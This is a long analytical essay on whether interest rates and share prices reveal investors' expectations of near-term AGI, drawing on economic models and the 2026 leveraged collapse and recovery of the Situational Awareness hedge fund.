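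Investors may instead have reacted promptly when the evidence changed. On February 19, there were only about a thousand confirmed cases outside mainland China, more than half of them from one cruise ship. South Korea then reported a surge in cases, and Italy found a large outbreak on February 21. Until then, investors could reasonably hope that governments would contain the virus, as they had contained SARS in 2003.

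A record high doesn't show that investors were ignoring the danger. Suppose the index would be worth 100 without a pandemic and 70 with one. If investors put the chance of a pandemic at 10%, the index should stand at 97, and a 3% difference is hard to distinguish from the effects of other news. If they raise their estimate to 80%, the index falls to 76, a drop of 22%. In early February, an index that priced in a small, carefully estimated risk would have looked almost the same as one that priced in none.

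Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that, from late January, shares in US companies that depended on trade with China did worse than shares in similar companies that didn't. This is direct evidence that investors had noticed the virus, but they treated it mainly as a problem for China and its trading partners. Most of them may still have badly underestimated the chance of a pandemic.

People who predicted the pandemic didn't necessarily make a better forecast of share prices. The S&P 500 passed its February record in August 2020, after governments and central banks had spent trillions of dollars. Someone who sold in February and never bought back would have missed the recovery. Investors who sold at the start of the 2009 swine flu outbreak would also have missed large gains, so correctly predicting one crash isn't enough to show that a method is reliable.

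Small markets where people could bet directly on the disease didn't do noticeably better. In 2021, Kalshi offered weekly contracts on COVID-19 case numbers, but Asterisk reports that they attracted only about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, prices in one market implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass a level they later passed.

### How the cases compare

The table compares these cases on four features that might determine whether the price came to reflect the better forecast. The entries for informed capital are rough, because only the betting markets have records of who traded.

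| Case | Betting against the price | Time until the outcome | Repeated feedback | Informed capital | What the price did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 1988 | Easy | Five months | Little | About a quarter | Was accurate |
| Romney on Intrade, 2012 | Easy, but deposits were slow | Hours on election day | Little | Too little on hand | Stayed wrong for hours |
| Trump after the 2020 vote | Possible, with limits or inconvenience | Weeks | Almost none | Too small | Stayed wrong for weeks |
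| Polymarket, 2023–2025 | Easy | Mostly days to months | Frequent | A minority of trading | Moved toward skilled traders' forecasts |
| Weather futures | Easy | Months | Every month | Probably most | Followed climate models |
| Coastal houses | Almost impossible | Decades | Rare | Little effect | Followed local opinion |
| Births and industry profits | Fairly easy | Five to ten years | Slow | Apparently small | Missed distant changes |
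| EntreMed, 1998 | Risky | Years | Little | Unclear | Jumped on old news |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Easy | Weeks | Rare | Unclear | Fell late or on time, depending on the reading |

In Iowa, traders couldn't sell short in the usual way, but they could get much the same effect by buying a full set of shares for $2.50 and selling the one they thought was overpriced.

Weather futures and coastal houses make the most useful comparison, because both depend on the same climate science and are sold in a country where many people doubt it. Futures prices followed the science, while house prices, if Baldauf and colleagues are right, followed local opinion. Futures traders could bet either way and learned the result within months, whereas nobody could sell houses short and the outcome was decades away. The comparison doesn't show which of these two differences mattered more.

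The demographic study suggests that being able to sell short is not enough for a minority's better forecast to set the price. Investors could buy or short shares in most of the industries, but the profits were too distant for many of them to care. A short wait isn't enough either. The outcome of the Intrade market was hours away and the correct price was visible on another exchange, but the people who knew it couldn't get enough money to Intrade.

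The effect of a short wait is harder to separate from the effect of repeated feedback, because markets that settle quickly usually also settle often. The 2020 election market is a partial exception. It settled within weeks, but it depended on a question that no earlier election had tested, and the price stayed wrong. That suggests feedback matters apart from the length of the wait, although the fees and limits could also explain the result. People remember these cases because a price was strikingly right or wrong, so the cases can't show how often a correct minority fails.

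Of the cases in the table, the demographic one most resembles long-term government bonds. Hedge funds can short these bonds easily, but AGI may be years away and investors have no earlier arrivals to learn from. Nobody disputes how many children were born, so investors who studied birth records only had to wait for others to look, but AGI believers also have to persuade people who have looked at the evidence and disagree.

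## What a believer in near-term AGI would trade, and why some would not trade

An investor who expects AGI soon still has to decide what to buy or sell. AGI could make people much richer, put them out of work or kill them, and each outcome would affect bonds and shares differently. Chow and colleagues based their 2023 argument on real interest rates because they thought rapid growth and extinction would both raise them.

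### Why growth and extinction should raise real rates

Their argument starts from the Ramsey rule, a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth in consumption. Rho (ρ) measures how much people prefer money now to money later, partly because they might not live to spend it. Sigma (σ) measures how much people want to even out their consumption over time.

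An extra dollar usually matters less to people as they get richer. When σ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. Someone who expects to be far richer next year therefore has little reason to save and some reason to borrow. If most people expect this, few want to lend, and borrowers have to offer more interest.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 1 + 2 = 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

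Extinction risk raises ρ. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year, and he can borrow $10 at no interest. He will repay the $10 only if he survives, so his expected repayment is $5. If his income won't change, he will want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%. By the same reasoning, a 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to the rate.

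Nobody has measured how markets respond to the risk of human extinction, so Chow and colleagues looked at people who learn that their own lives will be longer or shorter. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which lowers life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the prediction that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner. But they are an imperfect guide to extinction risk, because someone who expects to die at 60 still has decades to plan for and may want to leave money to relatives.

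One critic of the post replied that a sensible person plans for the futures in which he survives, where heavy borrowing would ruin him. This is a good reason for believers to limit their borrowing, but not a reason to save as much as before.

### What AI forecasts imply for the 30-year rate

Since the date of transformative AI is uncertain, Chow and colleagues calculated the interest rate from yearly probabilities of its arrival. They based these on Cotra's forecast, using 2% a year until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. They assumed that growth would stay at 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrived. There would then be an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30% a year and a 15% chance that everyone would die.

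Without transformative AI, their model gives a real rate of 2.8%. With Cotra's probabilities, the 30-year rate is 5.9%.

The rate is far below 31% because investors value a distant payment mainly for the futures in which transformative AI hasn't arrived. If it has, they will probably be dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. Cotra's probabilities imply about a 37% chance that transformative AI won't arrive within 30 years. Discounted at 2.8% a year, a promise of $100 in 30 years is worth $44. If the money is useful only in that 37% of futures, the promise is worth about $16, and an investor who pays $16 for it earns 6.3% a year.

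Chow and colleagues' model also gives 6.3% if transformative AI always causes extinction. If it never does, the rate is 5.8%, because AI might arrive near the end of the 30 years, when people would have had little time to get rich. The rate therefore depends far more on when AI arrives than on whether it is safe:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
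| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Inflation, central banks and an aging population can all change real rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI within ten years, but weak evidence that they give it no chance by 2043.

### Shorting bonds or borrowing

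Chow and colleagues told readers who still believed in short timelines to bet on higher interest rates. A believer can sell or short long-term government bonds, or buy a fund that shorts them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

The estimate that $1 trillion was available came from the bonds' duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when rates rise by one point. Privately held US government bonds were worth about $17 trillion, with an average duration of four years. A three-point rise would reduce their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that loss would fall on bonds with more than ten years left, whose rates the three expected to rise.

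This shortcut exaggerates the effect of large changes. It implies that a payment due in 20 years loses 60% of its value when rates rise by three points, but the actual loss is 44% if the rate goes from 1.6% to 4.6%.

Several of the suggested funds bet against ordinary bonds, whose interest rates include expected inflation. If AI raised real rates by three percentage points but lowered expected inflation by two, ordinary rates would rise by only one. The believer would be right about real rates but make about a third of the profit she expected.

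Their other proposal was to borrow at a low fixed rate and spend the money immediately, for example on AI safety research. This could be worthwhile even if the market never came to expect AGI, because the borrower gets the benefit now. But if AGI doesn't arrive, she has to repay the loan out of an ordinary income.

### From forum post to academic paper

In November 2023, the post became an academic paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. The paper focused on using interest rates to forecast AI, with less emphasis on how to profit from them. A 2025 version is titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*.

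The 2023 paper added better evidence that higher expected growth raises real rates. The post mostly compared rates with later growth in four countries, where both change slowly, so many data points reflected the same few trends. The paper used professional forecasters' ten-year predictions of growth and inflation for 89 countries. It also examined sudden changes in growth expectations caused by valuable new patents. In both cases, higher expected growth went with higher real rates.

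However, this evidence comes from small changes in expected growth. Chow and colleagues left out cases in which it changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to avoid distorted results. Transformative AI, as they define it, would raise growth by about 28 points.

The paper also describes situations in which faster growth wouldn't raise rates. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, an extra dollar will matter just as much to them after everyone gets richer. The same is true if AI keeps inventing new things that people badly want to buy. Extinction risk would still raise rates in both cases. (The paper defines σ as the inverse of the post's σ, so its version of the Ramsey rule divides g by σ.)

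### Why the winnings might be useless

A believer who correctly bets on AGI may have no use for the profit. A reply to the original post illustrates this objection with an imaginary machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then, its owner will be either dead or too rich to care about $100, so the machine is worth nothing to whoever owns it last. Nobody would want to buy it the day before, so nobody should pay for it two days before either. By the same reasoning, it is worth nothing today, even if everyone knows it will pay.

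If bets on AGI are like this machine, a believer is better off saving less and spending her money now. But her spending is too small to affect interest rates. The world saves very roughly $25 trillion to $33 trillion a year, so a billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion would reduce the total by less than 0.005%. On this objection, rates would rise only if perhaps tens of millions of people saved less. Real rates would then reflect the opinions of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed investors, and would be more democratic than Halperin thinks.

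The objection holds even if money keeps some of its value. Suppose a believer puts the chance of AGI at 60%, and the $1 contract on AGI costs 20 cents. Each dollar she bets returns $3 on average. But if AGI would make her ten times richer and σ is 1, a dollar won from the bet is worth a tenth as much to her as a dollar today. The expected $3 is worth 30 cents to her, so she keeps her dollar. She would bet only if she expected AGI to make her less than three times richer.

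If every investor were in her position, the contract would cost about 6 cents, even though they all thought AGI was more likely than not. The price would be low because they would have little use for money that arrives with AGI.

### Why a believer might still bet

A bet on interest rates can pay before AGI arrives, if other investors come to expect it. Someone who expects AGI in 2036 and thinks other investors will agree by 2033 could enjoy her profits for three years. Chow and colleagues conceded that an unsafe AI could kill everyone before investors reacted. They argued that someone who refuses to bet for this reason must expect AI to advance very suddenly and investors to be very slow to anticipate it.

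According to the objection, rates still won't rise until ordinary people save less, because other believers have no reason to bet either. This seems too strong, because some investors already own long-term bonds. A believer who owns a 30-year bond can exchange it for bonds that pay next year, when she will still have a use for the money. If enough investors did this, long-term rates would rise without anyone saving less in total.

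However, a believer can do this only with bonds she owns. Someone with $1 billion of long-term bonds can sell them all, but the objection still gives her little reason to short more. Her influence on the price then depends on her wealth, as in Shah's account.

Money may also remain useful after AGI. In reply to the objection, Shulman said he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it. They mostly bought AI shares instead of betting on interest rates, and liked cheap 30-year mortgages. They thought there was some chance that property rights would survive. Shulman argued that governments that want to build AGI need chips and skilled people, so they have a reason to promise that investors can keep their profits. Some investors would also want to give the money away.

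The objector agreed that money might still matter. The reply used the original post's assumptions only to show that the post's conclusion didn't follow from them.

This makes it harder to use interest rates to forecast AGI. Believers have little reason to bet on AGI if money will lose most of its value afterward. If money keeps its value, they have more reason to bet, but growth has less effect on interest rates. A bet on higher rates makes most sense for someone who thinks other people will stop saving, and who expects either to still want the money after AGI or to collect it early.

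### Why AGI could lower interest rates

Economists also disagree about whether expecting AGI would raise rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker's argument that growth can bring better goods as well as more of them. Someone who expects AI to produce a treatment that adds 20 years to their life might save more to afford it. If most people did this, rates would fall.

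A reply to *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepts that new goods make it impossible to read investors' beliefs about AGI directly from interest rates. But it argues that most investors who expected their consumption to grow much faster would still expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. That seems likely if they expect to share in the growth.

Many people may not expect to share in the gains from AI. Two papers by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, study economies in which people gain unequally from AI or compete over the gains. The papers reach opposite conclusions about interest rates.

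*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will replace all human workers and that their wages will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of AI labor depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more AI labor. Households therefore race to own capital before AI arrives.

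Owning capital now has two benefits, the usual return and a larger claim on AI labor. Bonds don't provide that claim, so they must pay more interest. If a machine earns 2% a year and its owner values the claim at another 8%, an investor will want about 10% interest to lend money instead of buying a machine.

The table gives Maresca's results for the first year, using forecasts based on Cotra and on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

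| Forecast | One-year rate without the race | One-year rate with it | 30-year rate without the race | 30-year rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

The race makes every household worse off. They all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so each gets the same share of AI labor as it would have without the race, but consumes less in the meantime. Households initially save about 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme.

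The high rates also depend on the assumption that bonds don't count toward a person's share of AI labor. If a government divided AI labor according to total wealth, including bonds, lenders wouldn't need extra interest to make up for not owning capital. The extra saving would then lower the return on capital over time, and interest rates would fall with it.

In his second model, AGI can lower rates. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect for owning shares instead of safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%. Rates fall slightly for loans of every length.

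Uncertainty about who will gain can keep real interest rates low even when people expect fast growth. Suppose consumption will grow by 11% on average, but each saver has an equal chance of consuming 50% more or 28% less, and nobody can insure against losing out. If everyone were certain of 11% growth, the Ramsey rule would give a real rate of 12%, with ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With the uncertainty, the rate is about minus 2%, because people want savings in case they lose out and accept a small loss to get them.

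Wachter and Wachter (2026) find a small rise in the safe interest rate instead. They estimate how much investors expect from AI using investment by five large companies, which went from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. In their model, expected long-term growth is about 7% a year but very uncertain, and the safe rate rises by about half a percentage point. If people were certain that growth would go from 2% to 7%, the rate would rise by five percentage points under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1.

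More investment could also raise rates. The economist Tyler Cowen compared AGI to billions of new workers joining the world economy at about the same time, and thought it could plausibly increase investment by 5% or more of US GDP. Companies would compete to borrow, which would push rates up even if nobody saved less. But they might also borrow heavily to build data centers for ordinary AI products, so a rise in real rates wouldn't prove that investors expected AGI.

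### What share prices can reveal

Shares in AI companies can rise long before AGI arrives, as sales grow and investors raise their forecasts. Shulman pointed out that this could happen even if AGI eventually killed every shareholder, provided enough investors expected their shares to remain valuable.

Comparing how investors value different kinds of companies could also help show whether they expect AGI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) says that if they did, companies that build AGI or supply what it needs should be expensive, and companies it could replace should be cheap.

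Chow and colleagues argued against using share prices to forecast AGI. Fear of extinction wouldn't raise share prices, since shares would be worthless if humanity died out. Even if AI is safe, higher interest rates make future profits less valuable today, which could cancel the benefit of faster growth.

The result depends on σ. A share whose yearly dividend D grows at rate g forever is worth

D / (r − g)

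Suppose the dividend is $1 and grows as fast as the economy, ρ is 3%, and the Ramsey rule sets r:

| σ | Share price with 2% growth | Share price with 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | $100 |
| 1 | $33 | $33 |
| 2 | $20 | $14 |

Doubling the growth rate can double the share price, leave it unchanged or lower it by more than a quarter. Economists usually put σ between 0.5 and 5, so they can't predict which will happen. These outcomes are for the stock market as a whole, and an AI company whose profits grow much faster than the economy could still become more valuable while other companies' shares fall.

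### Buying AI shares as insurance

Some people might buy AI shares because they are afraid of AGI. A worker who could lose her job to AI can partly protect herself by owning the companies that would profit. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, calculates how much this demand for insurance could add to share prices. An AI system wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and he warns in the preface that one result, about when households would block AI, is wrong as written. That result isn't part of the share-price calculation.

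In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises the economy's total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it. The household consumes 25% less, while AI companies' dividends more than triple. Chen assumes that people strongly dislike risk, so an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the advance as before. Investors will pay a lot for AI shares because they do well when investors most need money.

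If the chance of this advance is 0.5% a year, AI shares cost 15.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 11.1 times. At 1% a year, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3. If the advance also has a 20% chance of causing extinction, the figure for AI shares falls to 20.5, because investors might not be alive to benefit from the insurance those shares provide.

An investor in this model will pay twice as much for each dollar of AI dividends, even though she thinks the advance is unlikely in any given year, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. AI shares can therefore be expensive even if investors widely regard AGI as a remote danger.

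The size of this demand in real markets is unclear. The insurance works only if ordinary shareholders get a good part of the profits, but founders and early investors in private companies may keep much of them. Wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, and many have little reason to insure a salary. Chen compares the model with the rise of the technology-heavy NASDAQ index relative to the S&P 500, but faster growth in technology companies' profits could explain much of that rise.

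The fear of losing out also reverses the bet on bonds, because people who expect AI to make them poorer want safe savings as well as AI shares. With Chen's figures and no risk of extinction, a 1% yearly chance of the advance would lower the safe interest rate by about 2.4 percentage points.

Two investors who both expect AGI in 2035 could therefore trade in opposite directions. One sells long-term government bonds because she expects AGI to make her rich or kill her, while the other buys them because he expects to be unemployed. If they trade equal amounts, the price of bonds doesn't change, even if both are right about the date. Both might buy AI shares, but if the first investor mainly expects extinction, she would do better to spend the money.

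## The Situational Awareness fund, which bet on near-term AGI

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness* and launched a hedge fund with the same name. The essay argued that AGI could arrive within years and that hardly anyone outside the AI laboratories expected it. The fund's returns were very high for two years, but in July 2026 it had to sell most of its shares in little more than a day.

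### The essay and its backers

*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) describes the essay's main claims. Aschenbrenner thought that a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood how quickly AI was improving. He compared them to the few who saw in early 2020 how far COVID-19 would spread and shorted the market. AI systems had kept improving as developers used more data and computing power, and he expected them to continue improving this way.

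The fund's first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, who had argued in 2023 that believers in near-term AGI should buy AI shares instead of betting on interest rates, became its director of research. Jane Street invested later. *The loss of Situational Awareness* reports that the *Wall Street Journal* called this notable because Jane Street rarely gives money to outside managers.

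In a podcast interview when the fund launched, Aschenbrenner said that "if AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." He therefore hoped to profit once other investors agreed with him, which could happen before AGI arrived. He also expected money to stay useful after AGI, saying that "capital will really matter" in the following decade. A friend had joked that the fund insured him against AGI, since his investments would soar if AGI reduced the value of his labor, and he would still be young and clever if AGI didn't arrive.

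He knew that a correct forecast wouldn't be enough. "Not blowing up is task number one and two," he said in 2024, adding that the order of bets on the way to AGI mattered more than people thought.

### What the fund owned

The fund mostly bought shares in companies that supply AI developers, including the memory chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, and Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists cryptocurrency miners that had converted their sites to AI use. Memory chip makers made up more than half of the fund's holdings before the collapse, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*.

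The fund also shorted software companies such as Adobe. The cryptocurrency news site Bankless reported that the fund's filing for the first quarter of 2026 showed put options, which gain value when a share falls, on chip companies including Broadcom, AMD and Intel. US funds don't have to disclose their short sales or most foreign shares in these filings, so outsiders never saw the whole portfolio.

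The fund's largest known private investment was a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*.

### The collapse in July 2026

*The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players* (Morrow and Towfighi, 2026) reports that an index of 30 chip companies gained almost 90% in the second quarter, then lost more than 20% in July. Investors were worried about the cost of building data centers and the rising interest on the loans that paid for them. The fund's bets against software companies should have protected it when technology shares fell, but they lost money at the same time.

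The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital (cited in Roytburg 2026, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*). Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $360 and the fund's own capital is down to $60, so it owns $6 of shares for each dollar of capital. To get back to $4, it has to sell $120 of shares, a third of what it has left, in a falling market.

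On the Friday before the forced sale, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had gained 439% in the first half of the year and asked them for more money by August 1. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* cites the *Financial Times* for this. The financial writer Kim reports that several of the fund's largest holdings fell by 30% or more over the next three trading days. Kim thinks the request for money alerted rival funds that Situational Awareness was in trouble.

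Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner later compared this to a bank run. Goldman Sachs, one of the largest lenders, then demanded repayment. Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the 'Nostradamus of AI'* cites a *New York Times* report that the fund spent the next 30 hours trying to sell about $20 billion of shares.

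Aschenbrenner also tried to sell private investments, including $3.5 billion of his Anthropic stake, but the deal fell apart, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Roytburg. He negotiated past midnight with two much larger hedge funds, Citadel and Millennium. Before the market opened on Thursday, July 30, Citadel bought most of the public shares the fund held for over 10% less than their market price, and the fund repaid its lenders.

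That day, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fund had lost 67% in July and had come unacceptably close to a lasting loss of their capital, as Sen and Saini of Reuters reported.

The shares recovered almost immediately. Cabot Wealth's *Hedge Fund Intrigue* reports that the chip index rose about 8.5% in one session, while CoreWeave gained close to 20% and SK Hynix as much as 30%. If Citadel paid $90 for a share that had traded at $100, and the share then rose to $120, Citadel would have made a third on its money. Reuters couldn't determine Citadel's actual profit, but Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an award article, says Citadel sold the positions at a gain.

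In August the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, note that such an inquiry doesn't mean a firm is under investigation. The fund said it would cooperate.

### Back in the market by autumn

Stanciuc reported on August 6 that the fund had already made a new $400 million bet. CNBC's sources put its return to public markets in September.

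A filing on November 16 listed what the fund owned on September 30. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reports that the largest holding was $441 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian cloud company. The fund also had smaller stakes in four other companies and call options on Nebius, Sandisk, Bloom Energy and a fund of memory chip shares. The shares underlying those options were worth about $1.04 billion, but the options would have cost much less.

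A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. If the share falls, the owner loses only what she paid for the option, and no lender can make a margin call. The options are like Michael Burry's swaps in that respect. But they also expire, so an investor can lose everything she paid if the share rises a month too late.

In October, SharonAI fell 58%, Nebius fell 35%, and IREN, which the fund also held, fell 41%, according to CNBC figures in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. SharonAI fell another 11% in November. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares, they were then worth about $165 million, roughly $276 million less than on September 30. But the filing shows only what the fund owned on that date, and nobody outside the fund knows whether it sold before prices fell.

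In his third-quarter letter, dated November 24, Aschenbrenner blamed the July losses on the fund's borrowing and defended its view of AI. Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that Aschenbrenner was hiring a chief risk officer and expected the fund to borrow again eventually, but less than before.

The table shows what $100 invested in the fund at the start of 2025 would have been worth at the end of each period. The 2025 return comes from *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German investment site. The third-quarter return comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) describes.

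| Period | Return after fees | Value of the investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 193% | $293 |
| January to June 2026 | 439% | $1,579 |
| July to September 2026 | −65% | $553 |

Early investors were still far ahead, but most of the money probably arrived too late to earn those gains. Goldman reported in October 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. At these returns, $1.5 billion would have grown to roughly $8–16 billion by the end of June 2026. If the fund had $30 billion of its own by then, as the *New York Times* figures suggest, about half or more had come from new investors or their gains. An investor who joined at the start of July lost about two-thirds of her money within a month.

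### How large was the fund?

Reports of the fund's size and borrowing differ a great deal:

| | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $100 million (*New York Times*, in Entrepreneur) | About $225 million (Stanciuc) |
| Peak size | About $30 billion (*New York Times*, in Entrepreneur) | $45 billion (CNBC, in Hedgeweek) |
| Left after the sale | About $8 billion (*New York Times*, in Entrepreneur) | $10 billion (*Wall Street Journal*, in Roytburg) |

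The two peak figures may measure different things. According to the German article, the $45 billion included loans and private investments. If the fund had $30 billion of its own and $15 billion of loans, a 67% loss would have cost it about $20 billion. That would have left $25 billion of assets, made up of the $5 billion Anthropic stake and about $20 billion of public shares. The value of those shares matches the amount the *New York Times* said the fund had to sell. Repaying the $15 billion of loans would then have left $10 billion.

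This also fits a *Wall Street Journal* report that Citadel bought only the shares the fund had financed with borrowed money (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026, *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*). But other reports say that the fund sold all its public shares.

The reported borrowing is harder to reconcile with these figures. A fund with $30 billion of capital and $4 of shares per dollar of capital would have owned $120 billion of shares. It would have lost all its capital once those shares fell 25%, yet CNBC reported that four of its largest holdings fell more than 35% in July. The four-to-one figure may describe only part of the portfolio, or include options and short sales. The figures above imply that the whole fund had only $1.50 of assets per dollar of capital at the start of July and $2.50 by the time of the sale.

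### Did the fund move prices?

Even $45 billion is 0.18% of the $25 trillion assumed earlier for all AI-related shares. If each dollar spent on these shares raised their total value by $5, buying $45 billion of them would have raised prices by less than 1%.

The forced sale can't explain most of the July fall either. AI companies lost about $3 trillion of market value that month, according to Cabot Wealth. With the same multiplier, selling $20 billion of shares would remove $100 billion. Even with a multiplier of 20, the highest estimate so far, it would remove $400 billion.

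The effect on individual companies could have been much larger, because the fund concentrated its money in a few of them. Suppose it owned $2 billion of a company worth $40 billion, and the multiplier for that company was 2. Selling the whole stake would lower the share price by 10%.

The recovery on July 30 suggests that traders' fear of further sales had also held prices down. In *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (2026), Sosnick, who writes for the brokerage Interactive Brokers, attributes the rally to the removal of a forced seller. This explanation is plausible, since it is hard to think of any news about AGI that would have raised SK Hynix by up to 30% in a day. But Microsoft's very strong earnings report that week probably accounts for some of the rise.

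The fund may have influenced prices more through the people who copied it than through its own trades. Investors "pored over his SEC filings, seeking to buy whatever he was buying", according to The Free Press. In January 2025, technology shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model. Goldman reports that a major technology fund held back from selling after an analyst there said, "Leopold says it's fine."

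These stories fit Halperin's account and show that the fund had followers, but they don't show how far those followers moved prices. Filings also come out about six weeks after the date they describe, so anyone who waited for the November filing before copying the SharonAI stake would have bought after most of the fall.

The same attention hurt the fund in July. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that rivals worked out what it owned and shorted those shares, expecting it to have to sell. But Bob Sloan of the analytics firm S3 Partners found no evidence of widespread "predatory trading" in short-sale data. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack* reported that bets against the fund's largest holdings had risen for some companies and stayed flat or fallen for others. Both accounts could be partly right, because investors who already owned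 the shares could have sold them before the fund did without appearing in short-sale data.

### What the fund was betting on

The fund's results are a poor test of Aschenbrenner's AGI forecast. Its main holdings depended on a narrower claim, that AI companies would want more memory, electricity and computing power than suppliers could easily provide. Skeptics about AGI could accept that claim. An investor who expected AGI in 2028 could still avoid memory chip makers, because new factories might lower the price of memory before then.

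The fund's bets reflected this difference. It bought shares in some chip companies and put options on others, which makes sense for an investor trying to predict which supplies will run short. In his November letter, Aschenbrenner warned that superintelligent AI could weaken the competitive advantages of Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

The large gains up to June 2026 are therefore decent evidence that he understood the demand for AI infrastructure better than most investors did, but weaker evidence about AGI. The July losses are no stronger as evidence against AGI. After those losses, he still expected "a civilization of alien geniuses" in 2028 unless governments banned AI, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, a Hong Kong report on the letter.

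### Bad luck with borrowed money, or shares that cost too much?

The Decoder argues that Aschenbrenner could be right about AI, and that borrowing and timing caused his losses. Companies were still building the data centers he had predicted, and some of his shares recovered right after he sold them. An investor with no loans whose shares fell 40% and then rose 30% would have had 78% of her money left and could have kept waiting. The fund had to sell before the rise. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients withdraw their money after a loss, but here the lenders acted first.

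However, borrowing also produced some of the fund's earlier gains. Without loans, it would have lost less in July, but it would have had less capital and probably fewer followers. According to *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026), Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, blames investors' conviction, which leads them to concentrate their money and borrow more. Believers who are sure enough to move a price may therefore be the most likely to lose their capital.

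A less flattering explanation is that the shares had become too expensive. Gryc (2026), in *Situational Awareness and the Impending Market Volatility*, argues that the same excitement and borrowing that had driven prices up also brought them down in July. Many other funds had made similar bets. Asia-focused hedge funds that both bought and shorted shares lost an average of 18.6% in the first 28 days of July, according to Goldman Sachs data in IBTimes UK's *Citadel Acquires Bulk of Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Stock Portfolio*. As in the marginal-buyer model, optimists with borrowed money could have raised prices above what most investors would pay, until lenders wanted their money back.

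The October fall gives this explanation some support. Nebius lost 35% that month, long after Citadel had taken over the shares the fund was forced to sell, so July's low prices were probably not caused only by one fund's troubles. But the fall does not prove that shares were overpriced in June, because investors had new reasons to worry in October. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) mentions fears of a slowdown in AI development after comments by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in September.

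Both explanations could be true. AI infrastructure could be as scarce as Aschenbrenner expected, and investors could still have overpaid for the shares in June. If they did, the fund's buying moved prices further from the shares' true value, even if its AGI forecast was correct.

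## What bond yields and share prices have shown about AI

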